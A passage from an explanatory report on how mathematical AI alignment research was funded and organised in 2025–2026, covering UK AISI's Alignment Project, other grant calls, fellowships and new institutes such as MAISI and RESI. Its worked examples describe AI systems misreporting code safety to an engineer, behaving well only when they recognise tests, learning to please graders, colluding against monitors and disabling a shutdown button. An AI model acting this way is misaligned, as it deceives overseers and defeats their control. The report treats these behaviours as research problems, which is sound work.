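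His departure matters because the research on program games depended on him at least as much as on Conitzer. He proposed the simulating program, wrote the note on compatibility and co-wrote the paper on three or more players. Conitzer can continue with other students, and colleagues such as his former supervisor, Tuomas Sandholm, already write with the lab on game theory. FOCAL's broader subject would probably survive the loss of any one student, but program games are a smaller speciality and could fade if no new student takes them up.

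Universal AI depends more heavily on a single professor, Hutter. He co-authored the joint AIXI and Self-AIXI papers, supervised both Australian theses, and directs research at the new non-profit. He is also the third author of an AIXI paper that another supervisor announced as a student's success in the blog post *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023). Li's role at Waterloo is the clearest sign that the field can find support elsewhere.

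The two groups also have different funders. FOCAL began with $3 million from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss organisation, and $500,000 from the Cooperative AI Foundation, a London charity. Like Open Philanthropy, MIRI's main funder, both donors are philanthropies concerned with the future of advanced AI, but their combined gifts were less than MIRI received from Open Philanthropy in 2020 alone. The Cooperative AI Foundation relies on a $15 million commitment from one donor, Macroscopic Ventures.

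Hutter's side now relies more on the older funders. Leike could rely on university scholarships, but the Long-Term Future Fund, which also supported PIBBSS, helped to pay for the paper on joint AIXI. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) funds Wyeth. AIXI Labs also has grants from AISTOF, another AI safety fund, and from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, its only public funder. The organisation behind the PIBBSS fellowship is the lab's fiscal sponsor, receiving and administering grants on its behalf. Two PIBBSS fellows were working with the team when it started.

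The Cooperative AI Foundation's grant to FOCAL ran from 2021 to 2025, and the foundation has also funded professors at Harvard, Stanford and Oxford. It gave Joseph Halpern of Cornell University $123,682 to define what it means for an agent, or a group of agents, to intend something. In June 2026 it launched a $10 million call for proposals with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and ARIA.

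## Grant calls for alignment theory, 2025 and 2026

Competitive grants reach theorists who already have university posts. A funder publishes a list of questions and a budget, and reviewers choose among the proposals. The money goes to the researcher's employer, often to pay for junior staff, computing and part of a professor's time. When it runs out, the university still employs the professor. A PIBBSS fellowship, by contrast, supports a newcomer who must soon look for another job, and a new institute has to create its own posts. Grants can bring in senior people quickly, but those people can return to other subjects when the funding ends.

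Three funders ran large calls in 2025 and 2026: the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that funds scientific research.

### The Alignment Project

UK AISI, a research organisation within the British government, opened the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with £15 million. New partners raised the total to £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of this. The other backers include public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, several philanthropies, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024.

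More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and gave each shortlisted applicant a few weeks of help from an adviser called a research sponsor before a separate panel assessed the full proposals. Sixty won grants, about 7% of all applicants but nearly 60% of the shortlist, so most of the selection was based on a short first form.

Awards ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. If the whole £27 million went to 60 projects, the average was £450,000. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends 6 to 24 months for most projects and requires the lead applicant to have an employment contract, for the whole period of the grant, with a university, a research body, a non-profit or in some cases a company. Doctoral students can collaborate but cannot lead unless the host employs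 them. The agreement ends if the lead applicant moves to another university, so Elliott Thornley could not have kept a grant on these terms when he left Oxford.

The grants can pay a fixed-term researcher's salary but not training. Applicants at a webinar pointed out that the planned start, about two weeks after the decision, left no time to recruit anyone. Some hosts still recruited on a large scale. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) describes a two-year award that pays for five full-time researchers to study whether models can tell when people are testing them, a mainly experimental question.

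### Questions for complexity theorists

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sorts the call's questions by academic discipline so that complexity theorists or economists can find familiar material quickly. The longest list in UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* concerns debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. In a debate, two AI systems argue, and a person who could not have solved the problem judges between them.

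Suppose an AI claims that 1,024 numbers add up to a certain total, and the judge has time to look at only one of them. The AI must also state the total of each half. If the overall total is wrong, either the two halves don't add up to it or at least one half's total is wrong too. A rival AI points to a wrong half, the first AI splits that half again, and they continue until, after ten splits, a single number remains. The judge checks that number and can catch the error without repeating the whole calculation, which would take them far too long.

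Most real arguments do not break down neatly. In a debate between two AI systems, one might present a long argument containing a mistake that neither can locate, so the honest system cannot point it out. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. A newer method, prover-estimator debate, avoids it under certain assumptions, such as that claims rest on several independent pieces of evidence. The known proof that a suitable estimator exists uses an algorithm whose running time grows exponentially. UK AISI suspects that exponential running time is unavoidable, and invites applicants to prove this or find a counterexample.

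Even a successful proof would leave some errors. If a system is right 99.99% of the time and makes a million decisions, it makes about 100 mistakes. Standard learning theory treats these as random, but UK AISI warns that a sufficiently advanced AI might choose which decisions to get wrong. Those 100 mistakes could then be disastrous, even if the same number of random ones would do little damage.

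### Questions about learning and games

UK AISI's *Learning Theory* is mostly about how neural networks train and what they do in unfamiliar situations, but one of its questions comes directly from Vanessa Kosoy's programme. UK AISI wants a way of writing hypotheses that keeps AIXI's preference for simplicity but lets an agent work out its best plan in a reasonable time. A solution would help to close the main gap in Appel and Kosoy's result, which is that its algorithm is not efficient. UK AISI also asks for a proof of how well an agent can learn what an unknown program does, if the agent can run programs as part of its own thinking. This is close to the problem of logical uncertainty.

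The economics questions assume that an AI may have aims of its own. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* suggests extending a 2011 model of persuasion by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. Their example was a prosecutor and a judge, but the same numbers work for an AI that reviews software changes and wants an engineer to approve as many as possible. Of 100 changes, 30 are safe. The engineer knows the AI's reporting policy and approves any change that is at least 50% likely to be safe.

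If the AI reported honestly, the engineer would approve only the 30 safe changes. Instead it reports "safe" for those 30 and for 30 of the 70 unsafe ones, picked at random. A change reported as "safe" is then 50% likely to be safe, which is just enough for the engineer to approve all 60, even though she knows what the AI is doing. If she insists on 90%, the AI can get only about three unsafe changes approved. A stricter standard gets her better information, provided she keeps to it when she is in a hurry and a change looks 80% safe.

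A second question starts from Gabriel Carroll's 2015 work on contracts. Suppose an employer knows of one action an agent could take, which costs the agent 20 in effort and produces 100. The employer pays half of whatever the agent produces, so the agent would gain 30. The agent may have other options the employer doesn't know about, but it will choose one only if it gains at least 30. That option must therefore produce at least 60 on average, which leaves the employer at least 30.

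The guarantee fails if an option can cause great harm and the agent doesn't have to pay for it. An option that takes no effort and has an even chance of producing 200 or destroying 1,000 would earn the agent 50 on average, while the employer would lose 450. UK AISI asks which arrangement is best when such options exist. This is a sensible question to ask about AI systems, since they can't be fined.

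The call also covers program games, citing Moshe Tennenholtz's theorem and Caspar Oesterheld's work on how programs can achieve cooperation. UK AISI is partly interested in preventing such cooperation, because some safety plans use one AI to monitor another and would fail if the two cooperated against their overseers.

### Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences

Coefficient Giving, which also supports the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute, expected to spend about $40 million on its call for technical safety research, and possibly much more, according to the grants directory Granted AI. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest. The call covered 21 areas, of which Granted AI names adversarial machine learning, model transparency and the psychology of language models. Most of the named areas involve research on existing systems, but fundamental alignment research was also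 eligible.

The foundation also seeks out work to fund, beyond the applications it receives. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes training placements in which participants investigate possible grants, talk to researchers about neglected work they might take on, and draft a section of a future call under a programme officer's guidance. A theorist whose problem fits no published heading could therefore still be considered if someone at the foundation already thinks the problem is neglected.

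Schmidt Sciences offers larger and longer grants in its 2026 call on the science of trustworthy AI. One tier pays up to $1 million and the other from $1 million to more than $5 million, both for one to three years. Universities, national laboratories, institutes and non-profit research organisations anywhere in the world may apply, with overheads limited to 10%. A three-year award could support a short doctorate, unlike a two-year Alignment Project grant. The foundation prefers teams that span several laboratories and, in the larger tier, prioritises projects that are a main focus for the lead researcher.

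The call has three aims: to explain why models learn goals that fail in new circumstances, to improve how researchers measure and change what models learn, and to oversee systems whose work people can't check. A theorist could contribute to the first and third, but the whole call is about frontier AI, the most advanced systems. Earlier recipients of the foundation's safety money include the prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Zico Kolter and Arvind Narayanan. Aylin Caliskan received a $300,000 award in 2025 to study when language models reason towards a favoured conclusion (Tech Policy Lab, *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award*, 2026).

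Schmidt Sciences also helps to fund the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 call. Technion's *Schmidt Sciences*, a notice of that call, describes its subject as safety in a world of millions of interacting agents built by many different organisations. This is closer to Vincent Conitzer's research than anything in Schmidt Sciences' own call.

### What the awards pay for

The table covers nine awards whose subject the funder or recipient has publicly described. Seven are from the Alignment Project and one is from each of the other two funders. Each award counts once, under its main subject. A project counts as theory if its main aim is a mathematical model, a theorem or a method with a mathematical guarantee. "Agent foundations" means the same as in the count of PIBBSS projects. The table excludes awards for control protocols, which limit the harm a misaligned system can do.

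| Main subject | Awards | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Learning theory | 4 | Silverstein and Ganguli; Van Roy; Duchi, Van Roy and Johari; the University of Southern California team |
| Game theory | 1 | Bergemann, Morris and colleagues |
| Complexity theory | 0 | |
| Decision theory outside agent foundations | 0 | |
| Agent foundations | 1 | AIXI Labs |
| Other | 3 | LawZero; ELLIS Institute Tübingen; Caliskan |

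Nine awards are too few to estimate the proportions among all 60 Alignment Project grants, and publicity tends to favour well-known recipients. The lack of complexity theory awards in this sample may be due to chance. Two of the awards could also be categorised differently. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, an arrangement that complexity theorists study. Van Roy's project might belong under agent foundations if his model describes agents in general.

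Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT have the award closest to pure theory. They and their colleagues study how an AI's behaviour adapts to its users over time, and what UK AISI calls memory design, the choice of what an AI should remember or forget. A simple case shows why forgetting might matter. Suppose an AI receives the same request 99 times in tests and once in real use, and cannot tell the tests from the real case. Misbehaving would gain it 50 in real use and lose it 1 in a test, where it would be caught. The average payoff from misbehaving is 0.01 × 50 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.49, so the AI behaves. If it could remember enough to recognise the tests, it would behave in those and misbehave in the real case.

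Even with this protection, the AI would take the risk if the gain were 100 instead of 50. But a designer can calculate how many tests are needed for a given gain, and economists have long studied players with imperfect memory.

Ben Van Roy, at Stanford, plans a general model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk. In a second project, John Duchi, Van Roy and Ramesh Johari ask what data an AI needs to reflect people's honest preferences, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. More data of the same kind doesn't always help. Suppose 60 people slightly prefer answer A, gaining 1 each, and 40 strongly prefer answer B, gaining 5 each. If developers ask only which answer people prefer, A will win 60 to 40 however many times they repeat the survey, although B does more good in total (200 against 60). They need a question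 that reveals how strongly people prefer each answer.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, also at Stanford, work on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network during training. An ordinary optimiser resembles a ball that rolls downhill with friction and comes to rest in a valley that is hard to predict. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca's method removes the friction, so the ball keeps moving and the time it spends in each region follows a known probability distribution. If misaligned solutions took up nine times as much of this distribution as aligned ones, researchers would know the odds and could try to change them. However, they would first need another way to tell which solutions were aligned. The grant pays for theory and for tests at a meaningful scale.

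At the University of Southern California, Paria Rashidinejad, Mahdi Soltanolkotabi and Stephen Tu have $400,000 from Coefficient Giving. *USC Engineers Offer Solutions to Stop Unsafe AI Behaviors* (Tang, 2026) describes their plan to build mathematical guarantees into training instead of correcting each fault after it appears. Tu will draw on the theory of control systems, which keep machines stable in unpredictable surroundings. Soltanolkotabi will work on statistical guarantees that put safety into the objective a model trains on. Rashidinejad will develop algorithms that change a model in small, targeted steps.

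One target is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities or safety rules as it learns new ones. UK AISI lists how to bound this forgetting among the questions on which it knows of no prior work. A crude bound is easy to find but almost useless. If each update raises the rate of unsafe answers by at most 0.01 percentage points, 1,000 updates could raise it by as much as 10 points, far too much for a safety guarantee. A useful theorem would have to show that most of these small losses do not accumulate.

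The team also wants developers to be able to upgrade a model without rebuilding it. Any AI company would have a financial reason to fund this part of the grant's research itself. Like Yevgeny Liokumovich's PIBBSS project, the work concerns how a network learns, and none of it depends on a theory of what an agent is.

### Problems a panel can judge

Reviewers can compare proposals more easily when each one states what a result would look like. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria that applications had to meet: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and a team likely to deliver. A feasible proposal has clear objectives and a realistic path to them within its budget and timeline. An actionable one has tangible outputs. UK AISI pays monthly in arrears against milestones, and if a team can't complete its project, the funders may ask for part of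 the money back.

A complexity theorist can meet these conditions by promising to improve a known bound or show that nobody can improve it. Meeting them is much harder for someone who thinks the existing definitions of an agent are wrong but doesn't yet know what should replace them. Soares and Fallenstein's question about how an embedded agent should learn was still open after five years, and any milestones set for it would have been mostly guesses. Schmidt Sciences warns applicants against vague promises to "explore" a subject and asks for concrete experiments, analyses and points of comparison. ARIA, by contrast, let its theorists change a problem that turned out to be misconceived.

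The level of detail in the Alignment Project's own list supports the same conclusion. The list has ten numbered problems under debate but none under "moonshots", its heading for new ways to understand or avoid misalignment. That heading has only three recommended readings, one of which is Appel and Kosoy's paper. UK AISI cautions that the detail mostly reflects where it and its collaborators have worked so far, not what it considers important. That is a fair explanation, since UK AISI's chief scientist, Irving, proposed debate. But applicants who want a grant will still notice which problems the funder understands best.

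UK AISI had no preference between theory and experiment, or between immediate and long-term benefits. A public call makes a problem respectable to work on, because a professor can tell a head of department that a government pays for the research and that outside experts reviewed it. This is easier to defend than an interest picked up from a forum. UK AISI's listed advisers include Shafi Goldwasser of Berkeley, who helped invent the interactive proofs on which debate is based.

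Bergemann and Morris are the best evidence for this. UK AISI cited their work on information design and robust mechanisms when it explained to economists how economics could help with alignment. Seven months later, the two had a grant to work on it. They may have been interested already, or someone may have approached them. Either way, two economists with named chairs are now listed on a project about misaligned AI, and MIRI never had that kind of support for its 2014 agenda.

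The respectability is greatest for debate and the economics of incentives, where a theorem would count as a contribution in the author's own discipline. Program games and Kosoy's learning theory get some of it, because they are named in the call and scholars can state their open problems precisely. Updateless decision-making and the question of what an embedded agent is get almost none. The grant to AIXI Labs shows that agent foundations can win this kind of competition, but the lab's founders had a well-developed mathematical theory and had turned towards practical safeguards before they hired their team.

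Grant calls also need to recur for younger scholars to plan around them. When UK AISI announced its 60 awards, it promised to open another round in the summer of 2026. It now says on its website that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

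## Mathematical institutes and residencies, 2025 and 2026

From late 2025, several organisations set up courses, visits and longer posts for mathematicians who had only recently begun to worry about AI and still had to learn about alignment. Grant calls, by contrast, suit researchers who already know which alignment problem they want to solve.

Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’* describes an early example, a programme of nearly six weeks at the University of Sydney in November and December 2025. Institutes of this kind bring mathematicians together to work on one subject for a few weeks or months, and many of the visitors have permanent jobs elsewhere. The Sydney organisers wrote that many mathematicians wanted to contribute. Their programme was about what neural networks do and how they learn. Most later programmes share this interest,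 and agent foundations has received less attention in them.

### Courses and fellowships

By January 2026, PIBBSS had renamed itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, though its fellowship kept the old name. The new name leaves out the biological and social systems that the founders had wanted to learn from, but the fellowship still invites ecologists, political theorists and linguists as well as mathematicians. For mathematicians in particular, PrincInt worked with Iliad, which runs conferences and training in mathematical alignment research.

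Their first joint programme was a six-week research residency. Six weeks is very little time to learn a new field and produce a result in it. Iliad then replaced the residency with a month-long course, the Iliad Intensive, and a three-month research fellowship, both in London. Iliad runs the fellowship with PrincInt and wants fellows to have enough time for substantial research.

| Programme | Length | Place | What participants receive |
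|---|---|---|---|
| Iliad Intensive | One month | London | Teaching, travel, housing and communal meals |
| Iliad Fellowship, summer 2026 | Three months | London | An individual research project with a mentor |
| PIBBSS Fellowship, summer 2026 | Three months | London | $4,000 a month and help with housing |
| PIBBSS Fellowship, winter 2026–27 | About three months | Cape Town | $3,000 a month, housing, workday meals and a return flight |
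| Fields Institute postdoctoral post | Two years | Toronto | CAD $70,000 to $90,000 a year |

Iliad scheduled the course for April, June and August 2026 and later took applications for the autumn. It selects students for their ability in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science. The main topics are the theory of reinforcement learning, learning theory, interpretability, agent foundations, and ways to oversee AI systems whose work people can't check unaided. An equal split of 20 working days would give agent foundations four days, which is enough for a good mathematician to learn why an agent that searches for proofs takes the five-dollar bill instead of the ten, but hardly enough to start on a problem of their own.

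Students who do very well on the course may go on to the Iliad Fellowship, which is mainly for people who have a doctorate or are well into one. Iliad also considers other applicants who have done a lot of research. The course and fellowship together last four months.

The Cape Town fellowship is PrincInt's first winter programme and its first in the Southern Hemisphere. It runs from November 2026 to February 2027 and has room for about 20 fellows, as many as the first cohort had in 2022. The stipend is also the same as in 2022, though PrincInt now adds housing and most meals. The fellows have an opening retreat and, unlike the 2024 cohort, a closing one.

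With two fellowships a year, PrincInt can reach more people, but each fellow still gets only about three months.

### Two years in Toronto

The Fields Institute, a mathematical research institute in Toronto, offers much longer posts with PrincInt. Its Centre for Mathematical AI invites applications for two-year postdoctoral fellowships in a programme called Mathematics for AI Safety. Applicants need a doctorate in mathematics, statistics, physics, computer science or neuroscience. Mathematicians will mentor the fellows alongside safety researchers from PrincInt and two Toronto organisations, the Vector Institute, which works on AI, and the Schwartz Reisman Institute, which studies technology's place in society.

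The posts depend on funding for the programme. Selection was due to start in February 2026 and continue until the institute had filled every post. The institute's page lists no appointees, so there is no public evidence yet of a working group in Toronto.

Two years is eight times as long as a summer fellowship, so a researcher can try an approach, give it up and still have time to publish something else. The researcher then needs another job, and most university posts in mathematics go to people whose papers other mathematicians value. The Toronto programme's place in an established mathematical institute helps. But three of the four research themes at the centre that houses it are about using AI to help mathematicians, for example by translating their papers into a form that a computer can check, and only the fourth is about the mathematics of AI.

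The posting describes the subject as mathematical foundations for interpretability and lists several topics. In mean field theory, researchers describe a very wide network by the overall distribution of its neurons, much as physicists describe a gas without following each molecule. Renormalisation, another method from physics, repeatedly averages out fine detail to find which details matter on a larger scale. Data attribution measures how much each training example affected the result. For instance, removing 30 from the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30 lowers their average from 10 to 5. Retraining a large network once for every example would take too much computation, so researchers look for good approximations.

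None of the listed topics is a theory of what an agent is or how it should decide. However, the institute encourages applicants to interpret the list broadly, and one entry, the "learning-theoretic analysis of algorithms", might include work like Vanessa Kosoy's. She would still have to explain what her work adds to interpretability.

### Many parameters, one function

The list also includes the geometry of the "learning landscape", meaning the shape of the set of parameter settings that fit the data well. Singular learning theory, the subject of Yevgeny Liokumovich's 2024 fellowship, explains why this shape affects what a system learns.

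The model y = abx predicts y by multiplying x by two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*. It predicts 6x if *a* is 2 and *b* is 3, if *a* is 1 and *b* is 6, or if *a* is −2 and *b* is −3. The prediction depends only on the product of *a* and *b*, so no amount of data can single out one pair. The pairs that give 6x lie on a smooth curve with two branches. The pairs that give 0 form a cross, because the product is 0 whenever either number is 0.

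A Bayesian learner who uses this model spreads its starting probability over pairs of numbers, and some functions correspond to many more pairs than others. Suppose *a* and *b* are each equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The share of pairs whose product is within ε of 0 is

ε × (1 + log(1/ε))

where log is the natural logarithm. The share whose product is within ε of 0.5 is only about 0.69ε. The next table compares this model with the simpler y = cx, where *c* is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1.

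| Range of slopes | Starting probability, y = abx | Starting probability, y = cx |
|---|---|---|
| Within 0.01 of 0 | 5.6% | 1% |
| Within 0.01 of 0.5 | 0.69% | 1% |
| Within 0.0001 of 0 | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| Within 0.0001 of 0.5 | 0.0069% | 0.01% |

Both models can produce the same functions, but a learner who uses *a* and *b* initially assigns about eight times as much probability to a slope within 0.01 of 0 as to one within 0.01 of 0.5. At the finer scale, the ratio is about 15. This preference for the zero function comes from the way the model is written, not from anyone's choice.

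Sumio Watanabe's formula for the free energy, given earlier, captures the same effect. A lower free energy means stronger support from the data for an explanation. The formula adds a penalty for complexity, λ log *n* − (*m* − 1) log log *n*, to the total loss over *n* data points. In an ordinary model, λ is half the number of parameters, so it would be 1 for two parameters. In y = abx, λ is only 1/2, because the data constrain only the product ab. The value of *m* is 1 when the true slope is 0.5 and 2 when it is 0, because two lines of solutions then cross.

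With 10,000 data points, the penalty for an ordinary model with two parameters is about 9.2. For y = abx it is about 4.6 if the true slope is 0.5, and about 2.4 if the true slope is 0. Just counting parameters would therefore make the model look much more complicated than it is. Neural networks contain many redundancies of this kind, so the same mistake could be far larger for them.

The formula also predicts that a learner can switch abruptly from one rule to another. Suppose a network could learn either a simple rule with an average loss of 0.10 and a λ of 1, or a more complicated rule with an average loss of 0.09 and a λ of 6, and that *m* is 1 for both. After 1,000 examples, the simple rule has a free energy of about 107 and the complicated one about 131, so the formula favors the simple rule. After 10,000 examples, the simple rule has a free energy of about 1,009 and the complicated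 one about 955, so it favors the complicated rule. The switch comes at roughly 4,200 examples.

This matters for safety if the two rules behave differently outside training. For example, one rule might be to give the correct answer and the other to give the answer a grader expects. If graders sometimes make mistakes, the second rule fits the training data slightly better, and λ helps determine how much data it takes before the learner adopts it. λ is hard to calculate for a large network, so researchers estimate it by sampling settings near the one that training found. Developers also don't train networks by Bayes' rule, so the theory's predictions need testing on each kind of network.

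*Announcing Timaeus*, which introduced an organisation devoted to work on singular learning theory, presents the theory as a natural bridge between alignment and mathematics, physics and biology. Timaeus wanted established scientists to enter the field through concrete projects, and planned a pilot course at the University of Melbourne for late 2024. The theory suits this purpose because a geometer can contribute to it without first deciding what an agent is. For the same reason, it mostly leads to questions about learning. Even if researchers could predict exactly which function a network will learn, they would still need to say what makes a function goal-directed or open to correction.

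In June 2026, researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team formed a non-profit called Sequent. Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, reports in the newsletter *Import AI 461* that Sequent's founders think alignment "is not on track" and want methods that give more confidence in the safety of superintelligent systems. Sequent plans to divide its effort among several understaffed lines of research.

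### The Mathematical AI Safety Institute

In July 2026, Jacob Tsimerman, a professor at the University of Toronto, received the Fields Medal, the highest award in mathematics, for helping to prove the André–Oort conjecture. At the press conference, he announced that he would go to OpenAI to work on safety. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* reports that he considered a machine-learning lab the best place for this work. The next day, he told Understanding AI that he was using his new publicity to direct people into AI safety (*Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*).

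Less than seven weeks later, he instead founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), a non-profit, with Andrew Critch of Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. MAISI will be in the San Francisco Bay Area, close to many AI companies and safety organisations, with Tsimerman as scientific director. According to Jackson, in *„Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit“*, an interview for the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, it is hiring dozens of theorists from mathematics, computer science, physics and other fields. Coefficient Giving provided the first $10 million, and MAISI is looking for other funders. It will also work with OpenAI and other laboratories.

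The first research semester is due to begin in January 2027. Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, reports that MAISI will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty members to the Bay Area for a semester to learn from and work with the people who build the most advanced models. If each visitor cost $100,000, a semester for 30 would cost $3 million, and the first grant would pay for three such semesters with little left for permanent staff.

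A professor can easily accept a visit of this kind because the job at home is safe and an invitation from a Fields medallist is simple to explain to a head of department. The effect will depend mostly on what the visitors do when they go home. If they return to number theory, they will have contributed four or five months. MAISI belongs to no university and can't enrol doctoral students itself, but a professor who goes home with a good problem can give it to a doctoral student, who may work on it for years.

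BetaKit reported in July that Tsimerman was leaving Toronto, but Hemmadi wrote in September that Tsimerman had taken leave, which would allow him to go back.

MAISI plans to work much like a mathematics department, with seminars, working groups and guest lectures. In Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, Tsimerman says newcomers will first learn the existing theories so that the institute doesn't reinvent them. He describes the central task as finding out what a neural network has learned, how it thinks about the world and how it makes decisions, when all anyone can see inside it is a pile of numbers.

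This is closest to interpretability, but a theory of agents could help with it. Adam Shai and his colleagues found a fractal inside a small network because they knew from computational mechanics what an ideal observer's beliefs would look like. Someone who wants to find a network's goals or decisions would likewise need to know what form those might take.

Critch is a more direct link to agent foundations. He co-developed logical induction and has worked on programs that cooperate if they can prove that their opponent will. The 2014 version of that idea put no limit on the search for a proof, but a real program has to stop. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published in 2019. It implies that two such programs will still cooperate if each searches only proofs of up to *k* characters, provided that *k* is large enough.

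One of MAISI's two founders has made important contributions to agent foundations, but the institute's announced aims are broader. Hemmadi describes its purpose as developing "precise, robust, and reusable methods" to quantify the risks of AI. This description includes none of the five problems. In the *Time* opinion piece *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, Tsimerman (2026) makes a similarly general case for mathematics as a way to understand the foundations of a technology. MAISI's working groups could spend a lot of time on embedded agents or hardly any, depending on whom the institute hires.

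Tsimerman told Understanding AI that he expects AI to surpass professional mathematicians very soon at what they now do, and an OpenAI model had already disproved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős in May. Many of the other mathematicians Understanding AI interviewed expected AI to complement their work, at least for the near future. If Tsimerman is right, an institute of human theorists may not have long to contribute, which is a reason to start quickly and to concentrate on the work that is hardest to hand over to AI. Even if AI can prove the theorems, someone still has to work out which theorem would make an AI safe, and Tsimerman thinks nobody yet has the right ideas.

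### An institute led by cryptographers

RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, is a similar non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser, who advises the Alignment Project, and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded it with Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team to do so. They want to repeat what happened in cryptography, where people developed early codes by trial and error and patched them after they were broken. Researchers then defined exactly what "secure" should mean and built systems that met the definition under stated assumptions.

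One of RESI's first directions is likely to be verification and delegation. A classic example shows what a guarantee of this kind looks like. Suppose an AI claims to have multiplied two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and gives the answer C. To repeat the calculation in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. Instead, the checker picks a random list *x* of a thousand 0s and 1s after the AI has given its answer, and tests whether

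A(B*x*) = C*x*

The test takes about three million multiplications. A correct answer always passes, and an answer with any error fails at least half the time. A wrong answer has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 tests with fresh lists.

The guarantee holds regardless of the AI's intelligence or goals, because the AI can't predict the random lists. Safeguarded AI's gatekeeper was appealing for the same reason. But the test works only because mathematicians agree on what it means to multiply two tables. There is no such agreed definition of a safe plan, and RESI counts precise definitions of safety among the things it has to produce.

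RESI also aims to establish what is impossible under given assumptions, as Elliott Thornley's theorems about the shutdown button do. It could therefore take up corrigibility, though the topic isn't on its initial list of directions. That list includes incentives and strategic behaviour, modular designs, and legal mechanisms. The founders have yet to choose the leaders of the working groups.

### Should the work go through peer review?

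MAISI intends to publish as quickly as possible, through lecture notes, blog posts or other formats. Be Giant reports that MAISI will bypass peer review "when necessary", so some results may still go to journals. Tsimerman sees the work as a race against the growing abilities of AI. He says MAISI isn't interested in credit and would be delighted if somebody else solved the problem first.

Mathematics journals often take a year or more to decide on a paper, and if the founders are right about how fast AI is improving, a result could be out of date before it is published. But a researcher can put a paper online first, as Cole Wyeth does, and then send it to a journal.

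The greater drawback is the time it takes to write for referees and answer their objections. An extra month would use up a third of a PIBBSS fellowship but only about 4% of a two-year post in Toronto. PIBBSS's 2022 complaint about papers therefore applies much less to people with longer posts, and a semester at MAISI falls somewhere in between.

Giving up credit is also easier for a mathematician who has already won a Fields Medal. A young mathematician who spends a semester on AI safety and publishes only lecture notes may find it harder to get a university job afterwards. RESI, too, prefers sharing work early to publishing first, but it promises to support the credit and careers of junior researchers, though it hasn't explained how. A strong letter from Goldwasser would help a candidate a good deal, but a hiring committee would probably still want papers.

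Peer review also helps people who can't judge the work themselves. Some of MIRI's and PIBBSS's funders found they couldn't. MAISI is now looking for new funders, who will have the same difficulty. At first they can rely on Tsimerman's reputation, but he earned it for work on a different subject.

Quick publication has risks even when researchers are careful. The first language-model results from Thornley's collaborators were public for almost six months before the team corrected them for a problem with the answer order. Referees might also have missed the problem.

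Iliad has tried to combine speed with review. After its 2024 conference, it started the *Proceedings of ILIAD*, a conference journal meant to connect the Alignment Forum with academia. The first issue had nine workshop papers. The editors pay reviewers and ask them to write their own abstracts, so that readers can see what an independent expert thought of each paper. This is a sensible response to the shortage of willing referees. However, a mathematics department won't recognise the journal's name, and many of the people qualified to review for it already belong to the same small community.

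Established venues have accepted work on several of these questions when its authors could state a result in the terms of an existing field. *Philosophical Studies* published the shutdown theorems, the AI conference AAAI published the results on program games with three or more players, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published Critch's theorem. Papers that mainly propose a new definition are harder to publish, because researchers in existing fields have not agreed that they need it. Lecture notes suit such work until someone uses the definition to prove something.

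Computers may eventually do some of the checking that referees do now. RESI plans to use AI to write and check proofs, and researchers at the Fields Institute are translating advanced mathematics into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. They report that Lean's main library contains almost all of undergraduate mathematics but is still far from current research in most fields. A theorist would often have to translate much of the missing mathematics into Lean before a computer could check a new result.

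A verified proof can also use a bad definition. Suppose someone defines a corrigible agent as one that shuts down if its button is pressed, and a computer confirms that a design meets this definition. An agent that destroys the button also meets the definition, because nobody can then press it. The proof would contain no mistake, so a reader would have to notice that the definition was wrong.
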